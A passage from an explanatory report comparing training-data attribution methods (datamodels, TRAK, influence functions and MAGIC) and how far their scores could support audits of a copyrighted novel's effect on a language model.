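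| Task | TRAK: models trained | TRAK: LDS | Datamodels: models trained | Datamodels: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 0.199 |
| ImageNet photographs | 100 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 0.145 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 10 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 0.344 |

Park and colleagues report that TRAK reduces computation by more than a factor of 100 on average. Datamodels outperform TRAK when they are fitted to enough training runs, but the table's CIFAR-10 comparison uses far fewer than the original 300,000.

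TRAK was a clear advance in 2023, when the older methods in the comparison mostly scored below 0.12. But its score of 0.271 is still low, even against a ceiling of 0.75. TRAK and datamodels also score individual images differently. Among images with nonzero datamodel coefficients, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.26, even when TRAK used 100 models. Two experts could therefore predict the behaviour of models trained on random subsets about equally well and still give very different scores to the same author's work.

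The paper's language experiment is more encouraging. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on short texts that stated facts. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest for a set of questions reduced accuracy by 34%, but removing the texts that stated the answers reduced it by only 12%. As in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments, the model had evidently learned from texts that a search for the fact would miss.

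### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Methods that need little compute have improved since TRAK, but not enough to settle a dispute by themselves. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times. Three approximations of influence scored 0.184, 0.257 (EK-FAC) and 0.387, while MAGIC, which computes influence exactly through the whole training run, scored 0.983. Vary and colleagues got 0.464 on a similar task by averaging EK-FAC over ten models.

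Scores also depend heavily on the set-up, so a published score is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports a score of 0.641 on a small language model, but on a larger one with 160 million parameters, no method did measurably better than any other because noise kept all their scores low. It also reports 0.029 for a version of TRAK that used five checkpoints on a two-class image task. Park and colleagues had reported 0.203 with five models.

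Some benchmarks measure how useful data attribution methods are in practice rather than how well they predict the results of retraining. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler techniques were sometimes competitive. These tasks are useful to developers, but a method can find toxic text in a dataset without showing what the model would have been like without it.

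### Many questions from one set of models

One important advantage of datamodels for an audit is that the most computationally demanding step, training the models, happens only once. Ilyas and colleagues used the same 300,000 models to fit a separate datamodel for each of the 10,000 test photographs. An auditor who keeps the trained models needs only new measurements to answer a new question. Novelists, newspapers and programmers could all use the same models to ask about their own work, and nobody would have to choose the removal sets in advance.

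The method also averages over training noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 150,000 models were trained with each image and about 150,000 without it, so any one model's random seed had little effect.

The drawback of this averaging is that a datamodel describes the training process rather than the model the company released, which was not among the models used to fit it. It therefore suits a dispute over a licence better than a complaint about one model's output.

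### Predictions away from the fitted size

An audit usually concerns a small removal from the full dataset, but the models behind a datamodel may be missing half of it. The four-number example shows what can go wrong. Here are the datamodel's predictions for removing one number from the full set, next to the actual effects:

| Number removed | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +2 |
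| 4 | 0 | +1.33 |
| 6 | −1 | +0.67 |
| 20 | −8 | −4 |

The datamodel fits every pair perfectly, and its predictions here correlate perfectly with the truth. Yet it doubles the effect of the 20 and gets the sign wrong for the 6. Each number makes up half of the data in a pair but only a quarter of the full set. The 0.96 correlation on CIFAR-10 is likewise good evidence that datamodels rank removals correctly, but a court assessing damages would also need to check the sizes of the predicted effects.

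Fixing the subset size can also hide a benefit that all items share. Suppose the dataset contains 10,000 books and each adds 0.0006 points to a benchmark score, as in the earlier example about Meta's expert. Models trained on random halves all get the same score because each half contains 5,000 books, so the fit puts the whole benefit into the baseline and gives every book a coefficient of zero. An auditor can avoid this by using subsets of different sizes.

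The evidence on how well scores carry over between subset sizes is mixed. Park and colleagues found that TRAK did well on mostly the same test images with 50% subsets as with 75% subsets. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which studies image generators, reports an LDS for TRAK of 0.235 with 25% subsets but 0.017 with 75% subsets when model behaviour was measured by a standard image-quality score. With a different quality measure, TRAK did better on the larger subsets.

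The effects of small removals seem especially hard for approximate methods to predict. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1% subsets from the data used to fine-tune a language model with 2 billion parameters, the best earlier methods, including TRAK, predicted the results no better than guessing. Taking one novel out of ChatGPT's training data would remove far less than 1% of it.

### Effects that don't add up

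A linear datamodel gives each item the same effect whatever else is in the data, so it can't represent overdetermination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with four sources. Suppose two biographies name the city where an author was born, two atlases place that city in a country, and a model needs one book of each kind to name the country. The four books are equally useful, so they get equal coefficients, and the datamodel predicts the same result for any two of them. But only four of the six possible pairs work, because two biographies or two atlases aren't enough to name the country.

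Heidari and colleagues replace the sum with a function that can also multiply contributions together. On a reasoning task with 24 groups of data, which they built to have strong interactions, a linear datamodel explained about 33% of the variation after 1,024 training runs, compared with 93% for their best version. The gap was smaller when they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B, where the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation and theirs explained 67%, or 73% when they combined several fits. On a news classification task, simpler methods were better overall. An auditor should therefore try both kinds of function and check them on subsets that weren't used to fit either one, particularly when the data contains many near-copies.

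### Where an audit could use datamodels now

Nobody can do this for large language model pretraining with single documents as units. At the earlier estimate of $9 million per run for a 70-billion-parameter model, 300,000 runs would cost $2.7 trillion. Even the few hundred runs needed to calculate an LDS are too many. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) calls such tests prohibitively expensive for routine tuning of an attribution method.

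*LoRIF* recommends a substitute test that needs no retraining. The test trains the finished model for one more step on the items that a method ranks highest, then measures how much more probable the query becomes. Methods that did well on this test mostly had a high LDS too. But the test measures the effect of training on the items again, and a model that has already learned everything it can from a book may barely change.

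Fitting a datamodel is much more practical for fine-tuning, because each run starts from the same pretrained model and uses far less data. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 8,000 times for their public results. If a hospital fine-tuned a small model on its patients' records, an auditor could plausibly fit a datamodel to find out how much each clinic's records contributed. The datamodel would cover only the fine-tuning data, and the pretrained model might already have learned the same things from other data.

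Using whole sources as units also makes the problem much smaller, since eight sources have only 256 possible combinations. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on every combination, using six model configurations and three seeds, for a total of 4,608 runs. An auditor who does this can look up the result of removing any combination of sources instead of predicting it.

For pretraining, an auditor could limit the experiment to combinations close to the real dataset. Training on all eight sources, and on every combination that leaves out one or two, takes 37 runs. That would cost about $1.2 million for the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the earlier table and about $330 million for the 70-billion-parameter one. For large models, the auditor would therefore have to use small proxy models and accept their weaknesses. The auditor could then measure directly how much each source matters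 and whether any two can substitute for each other.

The auditor has to choose the sources before training starts, and the parties will probably disagree about them. If all books form one source, the results can't isolate the effect of one publisher's catalogue. If each publisher is a separate source, the number of runs grows quickly, and each publisher's effect may again be too small to distinguish from noise.

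## Influence functions computed on the finished model

An influence function is computed from derivatives of the finished model, so it needs only the training run the developer has already done, whereas fitting a datamodel takes hundreds or thousands of runs. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation changes an estimate. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang made it practical for moderately sized neural networks in 2017.

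The method would suit auditors well if it worked, because they could apply it to the model people are complaining about. The evidence so far suggests it is useful for finding text worth investigating, but not for measuring how much that text changed the model.

### Deriving the formula

The method replaces removal, which is all or nothing, with a small change in weight. Let θ stand for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for its loss on item z, and n for the number of training items. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss. Now add a little extra weight ε to item z, so that training minimises:

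average loss over all items + ε × L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to −1/n cancels item z completely. The derivation then has four steps:

1. At the lowest point of this objective, its slope is zero.
2. If ε changes slightly, item z adds some slope, and the weights have to move until the total slope is zero again. How far they move depends on how sharply the average loss curves. The weights therefore change at a rate of −H⁻¹∇L(z).
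3. The behaviour measure φ changes as the weights move, at a rate of ∇φ. Multiplying the two rates shows how the behaviour responds to ε.
4. Removal means ε = −1/n, so multiply by −1/n.

The result is:

effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on item z, which measures how sensitive that loss is to each of the finished model's weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the estimated weight change larger in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and smaller where it curves sharply. ∇φ measures how sensitive the behaviour is to each weight. An item gets a large score if its gradient, adjusted for curvature, lines up with ∇φ.

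The signs of influence scores often cause confusion because papers define them differently. Zhu and Cangelosi measure how the loss changes when a training item gets more weight, so a positive score means the item is harmful. Sindlinger and colleagues instead measure the change when the item is removed, so their positive scores mark helpful items.

### The four numbers again

Take the model that predicts the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 20, and suppose it learned this by minimising squared error. It predicts 8. The second derivative of squared error is 2, so H = 2. The gradient of the loss on the 20 is 2 × (8 − 20) = −24. If the behaviour is the prediction itself, ∇φ = 1, and the estimated effect of removing the 20 is:

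¼ × 1 × ½ × (−24) = −3

The true effect is −4. The table gives the same comparison for every number, along with the effect on the squared error when the true value is 5.

| Number removed | Estimated effect on prediction | True effect | Estimated effect on squared error | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | +2 | +9 | +16 |
| 4 | +1 | +1.33 | +6 | +9.78 |
| 6 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +3 | +4.44 |
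| 20 | −3 | −4 | −18 | −8 |

Each estimate for the prediction is exactly three-quarters of the true effect, because the formula uses the curvature of all four items, and removing one item takes away a quarter of that curvature. With n items the ratio is (n − 1)/n, so this error shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

The estimates for the squared error are much worse. The model's squared error is only 9, so it can't fall by 18, and the formula wrongly gives the 20 a larger effect than the 2. This happens because the formula extends the current slope in a straight line, although the error follows a curve. An auditor could avoid most of this by shifting the prediction from 8 to 5 and measuring the error again, which gives a fall of 9, close to the true 8.

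Analysts usually score a group by adding up its members' scores. For the 2 and the 20 together, this gives −1.5, half the true effect of −3. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out that adding scores also over-counts near-duplicates.

### Why the formula breaks down for neural networks

The derivation assumes that training ended at a single lowest point of the loss. A large neural network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions. Inverting the Hessian then amounts to dividing by zero, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is undefined. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, at a point where it may curve downwards.

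Researchers usually avoid this problem by replacing the Hessian with the related Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature, and adding a small positive number λ to its diagonal. This step, known as damping, guarantees that an inverse exists but also changes the estimate. In the four-number example, λ = 2 would change the estimate from −3 to −1.5. An expert who reports the size of an effect therefore needs to report λ and justify the choice.

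Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the modified formula really estimates. They trained models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model, then retrained each one 20 times with a different random example missing. They traced the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to five causes:

- Influence functions start from the finished model, while retraining starts from scratch.
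- Damping keeps the weights close to where they already are.
- If training stopped early, a further run changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing item.
- The formula assumes a straight-line response to a change in weight.
- Software only approximates the inverse matrix.

For logistic regression, all five sources of mismatch were small. For neural networks, most of the mismatch came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. Bae and colleagues describe these three as differences in what is being estimated, and count only the straight-line assumption and the approximate inverse as errors.

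They call the quantity that influence functions do estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it directly, an analyst takes the finished model and adjusts its weights to minimise:

change in predictions on the training data − (1/n) × loss on z + (λ/2) × (distance the weights move)²

The analyst makes the model worse at item z while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. "Bregman" refers to the measure of change in predictions, which for squared error is the squared difference.

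The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with each alternative for five networks trained on handwritten digits, with loss on test images as the behaviour.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
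| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns show little sign of a consistent relationship, because with only 20 removals, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is hard to distinguish from zero. The match with the PBRF is much better, although it weakens when the comparison uses only rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is a poor substitute for a counterfactual model, however, because the adjustment starts from a model that has already learned from *Bunny* and discourages any change in its predictions of other texts. Whatever the novel taught the model about fiction in general could therefore survive. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error grew sharply as they removed more data, so the method is even less suitable for a whole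 library than for one book.

Later work has sometimes used the PBRF as the standard for accuracy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of items, tests its estimates against the PBRF instead of against retraining on the original objective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor practical performance. An auditor who reads that a method is "accurate" should check what the researchers compared it against.

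### Influence as a shift in the possible models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one item from a large dataset only slightly shifts the range of models that training could produce, and a single retrained model could be anywhere in that range. A low correlation between influence estimates and the results of single retrainings may therefore be weak evidence about the quality of the estimates.

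One proposal is to treat an influence function as an estimate of how leaving an item out of training would shift the model's weights. If an analyst moves a finished model's weights by the estimated amount, the result should resemble a random draw from the models that training without the item could have produced. A supporting proof shows that influence functions agree in the long run with differentiating through every step of training, apart from movements in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows for more than one best model, but it requires training to run for a long time with shrinking steps and to settle into a minimum quickly enough.

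In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two sets of estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly mattered. It is unclear how far this result applies to large language models, whose developers usually stop training earlier.

The two accounts could both be partly right. Settling the matter would require averaging over many retrainings with and without an item, which is rarely affordable. If Mlodozeniec and colleagues are right, influence functions are less suited to complaints about one product, because the scores describe what the training process tends to produce, even though an analyst computes them on the released model. It would then make sense to average the scores over several models, as Vary and colleagues did with ten.

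### Approximations for language models

The smallest version of GPT-2 has roughly 100 million weights, so its Hessian has about 10¹⁶ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 40 petabytes. Inverting the matrix would take about 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the number needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate. An older approach, LiSSA, avoids building the matrix but often needs thousands of repeated calculations, according to Zhu and Cangelosi.

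Sindlinger and colleagues describe four approximations that take less compute. All four need the gradient of every item they score, and the researchers shrink these gradients with random projections, as TRAK does.

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Passes over the data to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing, so every direction counts equally | 0 |
| TrackStar | A table of how the shrunken gradients vary together | 1 |
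| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer of the network | 1 |
| EK-FAC | The same, with a correction to the strength of each direction | 2 |

Gradient similarity is a simplified form of TracIn that uses only the finished model. TrackStar gives less weight to directions that dominate the queries' gradients, because these tend to reflect features that all the queries share.

K-FAC requires more computation than gradient similarity or TrackStar, but far less than the full calculation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the matrix would have 10¹² entries. K-FAC replaces this with one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for the inputs and another for the gradients at the outputs, two million numbers in total. To do so, it assumes that different layers don't interact and that the inputs and output gradients are statistically independent.

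In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They showed that the method could run at that scale but did not show that its scores matched retraining. The correction that distinguishes EK-FAC from K-FAC may not be worth the extra pass it requires. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared the two methods, the scores correlated at 0.97 or more and were almost equally accurate.

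In the DATE-LM benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, scoring about 10,000 conversations with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters took 1.25 GPU-hours for gradient similarity and 12 for EK-FAC. With an 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity took 8 GPU-hours, and they left out EK-FAC because it didn't scale.

These numbers are small because the dataset is small. Computing an item's gradient takes about as many operations as training on it once. Scoring all of the 70-billion-parameter model's training data would therefore take roughly as much computing as the original run, or $9 million at the earlier prices. That is far cheaper than a separate retraining for every item, but no cheaper than retraining once after removing a set of items the auditor has already chosen.

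A claimant who has a particular book in mind only has to score that book. At the same speed, computing gradients for a 100,000-token novel would take one GPU about two minutes, plus the work of estimating the curvature from a sample of the data. An auditor who doesn't know where to look has to score a sample of the training data and will miss some relevant text. For this reason, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about 5 million sentences.

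### Whether high scores find the right text

Until recently, most researchers studying influence in pretraining assumed they knew which text had taught a model something. Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026) tested this assumption by training GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, then training matching models without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each question, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences were among those removed.

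They also compared the scores with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The table shows the results for the largest grammar models and for two models tested on facts.

| What they removed | Highest share of the top ten | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "there are few" | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
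| Questions like "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About the same |
| Words like "anymore" after a negative | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods they tested, so the curvature seems to matter.

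A strict definition of success partly explains the low figures for facts. A sentence counted only if it named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, although the researchers had also filtered out many sentences that named just one. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences named only one. Some of these probably helped the model, but others look like artefacts. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

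The test was also easier than a real audit, where the auditor usually has only the model's output. The researchers scored each training sentence by the difference between its influence on a correct sentence and on an almost identical incorrect one. Without the incorrect sentence, the scores still worked for some patterns but not for reflexives or words like "anymore". Keyword search improved substantially on facts. The study used one seed per model, and it is unclear how far its results apply to much larger models.

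Sindlinger and colleagues also cite discouraging results at larger scales. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents that supported a fact among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that keyword search was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving text that stated the fact.

Neither result proves that the influence scores were wrong, because models also learn facts from texts that don't state them. To find out whether the high-scoring texts mattered, researchers have to remove them and retrain the model.

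### What happens after removal

Jiao and colleagues did this with models they had fine-tuned on several thousand facts. They compared keyword search with several attribution methods, including LESS, a variant of gradient similarity. The table shows what share of the supporting texts each method placed in its top 50, and how often the model still got the facts right after retraining without that method's top ten texts.

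| Model | Found by keyword search | Found by LESS | Still correct after keyword removal | Still correct after LESS removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 78% | 17% | 49% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 86% | 17% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 4% | 39% | 29% |

Keyword search was far better at finding text that stated the facts, but removing the text LESS found did more damage. A court that judged the two methods by reading the texts they retrieved would prefer keyword search, even though LESS had identified the more influential data.

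In another experiment, Jiao and colleagues planted texts containing false facts, such as "Canada" where the answer was "Italy". For the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity and a simple baseline that compares the model's internal representations of texts each found 63% of the planted texts in their top 50. But after each method's picks were removed and the model was retrained, it repeated the false facts 1% of the time for gradient similarity, 20% for the baseline and 27% for keyword search. Influence-type methods weren't always better than simpler ones, since the rate was 23% for LESS and 33% for another gradient method. The comparison doesn't include removing random texts, so retraining itself may explain some of the improvement in every case.

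The benchmark also shows how easily style can distort these methods' results. When the task was to find a few unsafe conversations among about 10,000, EK-FAC scored 0.61 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After the researchers added safe refusals of similar requests to the dataset, its score fell to 0.33. A dedicated safety classifier's score barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. In a dispute over a novelist's work, parodies and fan fiction might distort influence scores in much the same way.

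Jiao and colleagues found an even bigger problem for audits when they used the model's own unsafe responses as queries instead of reference answers. With Pythia-1B, LESS's score fell from 1.00 to 0.002 on one set of unsafe examples and from 0.72 to 0.006 on another, no better than random guessing. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients. Most complaints start from something a model wrote, so an auditor should test the method on model-written outputs before relying on it.

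Bouadi and colleagues compared origin and effect more directly in October 2026, using their small models trained on 5,000 artificial tasks. They measured the models' behaviour on 22 real datasets by ROC-AUC, a score for telling two classes apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four attempts, and removing the lowest-scoring tasks raised it by 0.003. These results are encouraging, but the comparison rests on only four random removals. Removing the top 10% lowered ROC-AUC slightly less than removing the top 5%, which suggests that noise or interactions between tasks played a part.

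The scores were much less informative about where a task came from. When the researchers used them to pick out tasks with a particular feature, such as missing data, the ROC-AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. Tasks with misleading shortcuts were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole dataset, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest did more damage than removing those that TracIn ranked highest.

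The method could also distinguish between tasks of the same type, which a provenance record would describe in the same way. Removing the highest-scoring shortcut tasks lowered performance on a related test by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for removing the same number of random shortcut tasks.

### How much weight an auditor can give the scores

Influence scores are useful as leads because they can point to text that shares no keywords with the output and that no one would have thought to remove. But they miss too much for a low score to show that a text had no effect. Suppose a model has learned a passage from *Bunny* so well that it gives every next word a probability close to 1. The gradient of the loss on that passage is then almost zero, and so is the passage's raw score, even if training on the novel is the only reason the model can recite it. Scaling the gradients to equal length avoids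 this, but the scores then run from −1 to 1 and no longer measure the size of an effect.

Rankings need to be checked against the results of retraining a similar model. In the GPT-2 tests by Quirke and colleagues and by Vary and colleagues, approximate influence methods had an LDS below 0.5. Rankings with that level of accuracy are useful to a developer choosing data in bulk, but too weak to decide which of two authors deserves more compensation.

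Influence scores don't prove an effect by themselves. They depend on the damping, the scaling and the choice of approximation, so a developer could change them by adjusting these choices. Even a perfect calculation would give the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) or a tendency of the training process, not the behaviour of a model that was never trained on the data.

An auditor can still use influence scores to design an experiment that does provide evidence. The auditor would use the scores to choose a set of training data to remove, pick several random sets of the same size and type, and retrain the model without each set in turn. Bouadi and colleagues' experiment is a reasonable template, preferably with more random sets and several seeds. This could be affordable for a fine-tuned model, but retraining a large pretrained model would cost millions of dollars per set, so the auditor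 would have to run the experiment on smaller models.

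## Exact influence computed through the whole training run

An influence function computed on the finished model relies on assumptions about how a change in the data would have affected training. In April 2025 Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC, which replaces those assumptions with a calculation through every step of the training run. Its predictions match real retraining almost perfectly in fine-tuning tests, but they failed in the only published test over a full pretraining run.

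### Working backwards from the finished model

MAGIC gives each training item an importance, a number that multiplies its loss. An importance of 1 is ordinary training, and 0 leaves the item out. The developer fixes the seed, the data order and every other random choice, so the same importances always produce the same model. The behaviour measure then depends only on the importances, and calculus gives its rate of change with respect to each one. If βᵢ is that rate for item i, the prediction for any removal set S is:

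effect of removing S ≈ −(sum of βᵢ over the items in S)

A new training process on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 20 can illustrate this. The model trains on each number once, in that order. Its prediction starts at 0, moves halfway towards each number in turn, and ends at 12.125.

| Step | Number | Prediction after the step | Shift in that step | Share that survives to the end | βᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
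| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/4 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 20 | 12.125 | 7.875 | 1 | 7.875 |

The analyst fills in the fifth column from the bottom up. The last shift survives in full, and each step halves all earlier shifts. Multiplying each shift by its surviving share gives βᵢ.

Removing the 20 leaves a prediction of 4.25, an effect of −7.875, which matches the table's prediction. Removing both the 6 and the 20 leaves 2.5, an effect of −9.625, but the table predicts only −8.75 because it counts the effect of the 6 as if the 20 were still there to halve it.

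The numbers also apply only to this training run. If the model had been trained on the 20 first and the 2 last, βᵢ for the 20 would have been 1.25.

### What one query costs

To work backwards, the program needs the model's state at every step, in reverse order. The state includes the weights and the running averages kept by the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Saving everything is impractical because standard software for computing derivatives would need terabytes even for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, according to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*.

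The REPLAY method saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. For example, it might divide a run of 1,000 steps into ten segments and save the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, divides that into ten, and repeats this until it holds ten consecutive states. After working backwards through those, it deletes them and recreates the ten before them. It holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, but the rerunning brings the total computation to about four training runs.

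Quirke and colleagues, who released the first public version of MAGIC, added a variant that works without the extra rerunning that longer runs otherwise require. This variant needs more storage, on the order of 1,000 saved states for a run of a million steps.

In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom put the cost of one MAGIC query at three to five times the cost of training, or $27 million to $45 million for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate. A query estimates how removing any set of training data would affect one behaviour, while a retrained model can be tested on every behaviour but only for the set that was removed. To learn how each of the 194 works in the authors' lawsuit affected one benchmark, an auditor would need either a single query or 194 retrained models costing about $1.7 billion. But if the auditor has already decided what to remove, retraining is cheaper and involves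 no approximation.

### How well the predictions match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with the same seed and data order. They then calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and earlier methods did no better than chance.

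MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the effects almost exactly in the plotted examples. Predictions from the older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, had the wrong order of magnitude.

The prediction is still a straight-line estimate, so it gets less accurate as the removal set grows. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds, in which MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 for 1% removals to 0.78 for 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the score stayed above 0.99 for both removal sizes.

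Random subsets are also an easier test than most audits would be. Items in a random 1% of the data push the model in different directions, and many of their effects cancel out. One publisher's novels may all push the same way, which would move the model further from the point where the straight line fits. MAGIC can also miss the effect of removing a whole group of near-copies. In the earlier example of 100 websites with the same passage from *Bunny*, making one copy slightly less important changes almost nothing, so the 100 rates add up to almost nothing too.

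Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly text chosen for its link to hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%. This is good evidence that the scores identify tokens that affect the loss. It doesn't test whether MAGIC can predict how much a targeted removal will change the loss, because the experiment compared the result with a random removal and not with a predicted value.

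### Training has to respond smoothly

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the importances changes the rates βᵢ only slightly. Ordinary training often isn't smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that standard routines gave derivatives that were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They made training smoother for an image classifier by widening the network, scaling down its final output and moving one type of layer. These changes slightly reduced its accuracy.

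Language models usually need a change to the optimizer as well. The popular Adam optimizer divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. Adding a small constant inside the root fixes this, but the constant has to be the right size. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) studied small models learning arithmetic and found that some scores were infinite without the constant. A constant of 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96 over a short stretch of training, but with 10⁻⁴ or more, the model never learned the arithmetic.

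If a developer trained the released model without such changes, an auditor who adds them later will be studying a different model. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the calculation from there. The scores then omit any effect of data the model saw before that point.

### Long runs and short windows

Lee and colleagues ran the most demanding test of MAGIC so far. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on data that was half web text and half arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", verbal descriptions and computer code. The models were trained on multiplying and then adding, and tested on 200 problems in the opposite order, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

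MAGIC failed over the full run of the smaller model. The running derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards. Growth of 0.4% per step over 30,518 steps multiplies a number by about 10⁵³. The usual number format can only hold values up to about 10³⁸, so almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining.

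They had much more success with short windows, in which they restarted from a checkpoint and attributed only the next few steps.

| Model | Steps attributed | Text blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86 million | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86 million | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 86 million | 30,518, with the cap | 64 | 0.17 to 0.22 |
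| 152 million | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The full-run scores rest on only 12 retrained models per seed, so the true scores could easily be zero. Shorter windows often had larger batches, which makes it hard to separate the effects of window length and batch size. Either way, whether MAGIC works depends on the training recipe, and a good score in one setting doesn't carry over to another.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in methods that need less computation because they follow the training run only approximately. Errors grew with the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and with the number of training steps remaining. For one small image classifier, the correlation with retraining was 0.79 at a low learning rate and 0.09 at one 100 times higher. The formula also has to match the optimizer, but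 most of these methods assume a simple optimizer even when the developer used a version of Adam. Correcting this for GPT-2 raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 at one learning rate and from 0.48 to 0.84 at another.

Even valid scores apply to only one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different batch sizes, optimizers or constants, the rankings were practically unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Runs with different seeds gave similarly low correlations. A book that ranks near the top in one run might therefore rank anywhere in the next, so these rankings are a poor basis for setting an author's licence fee.

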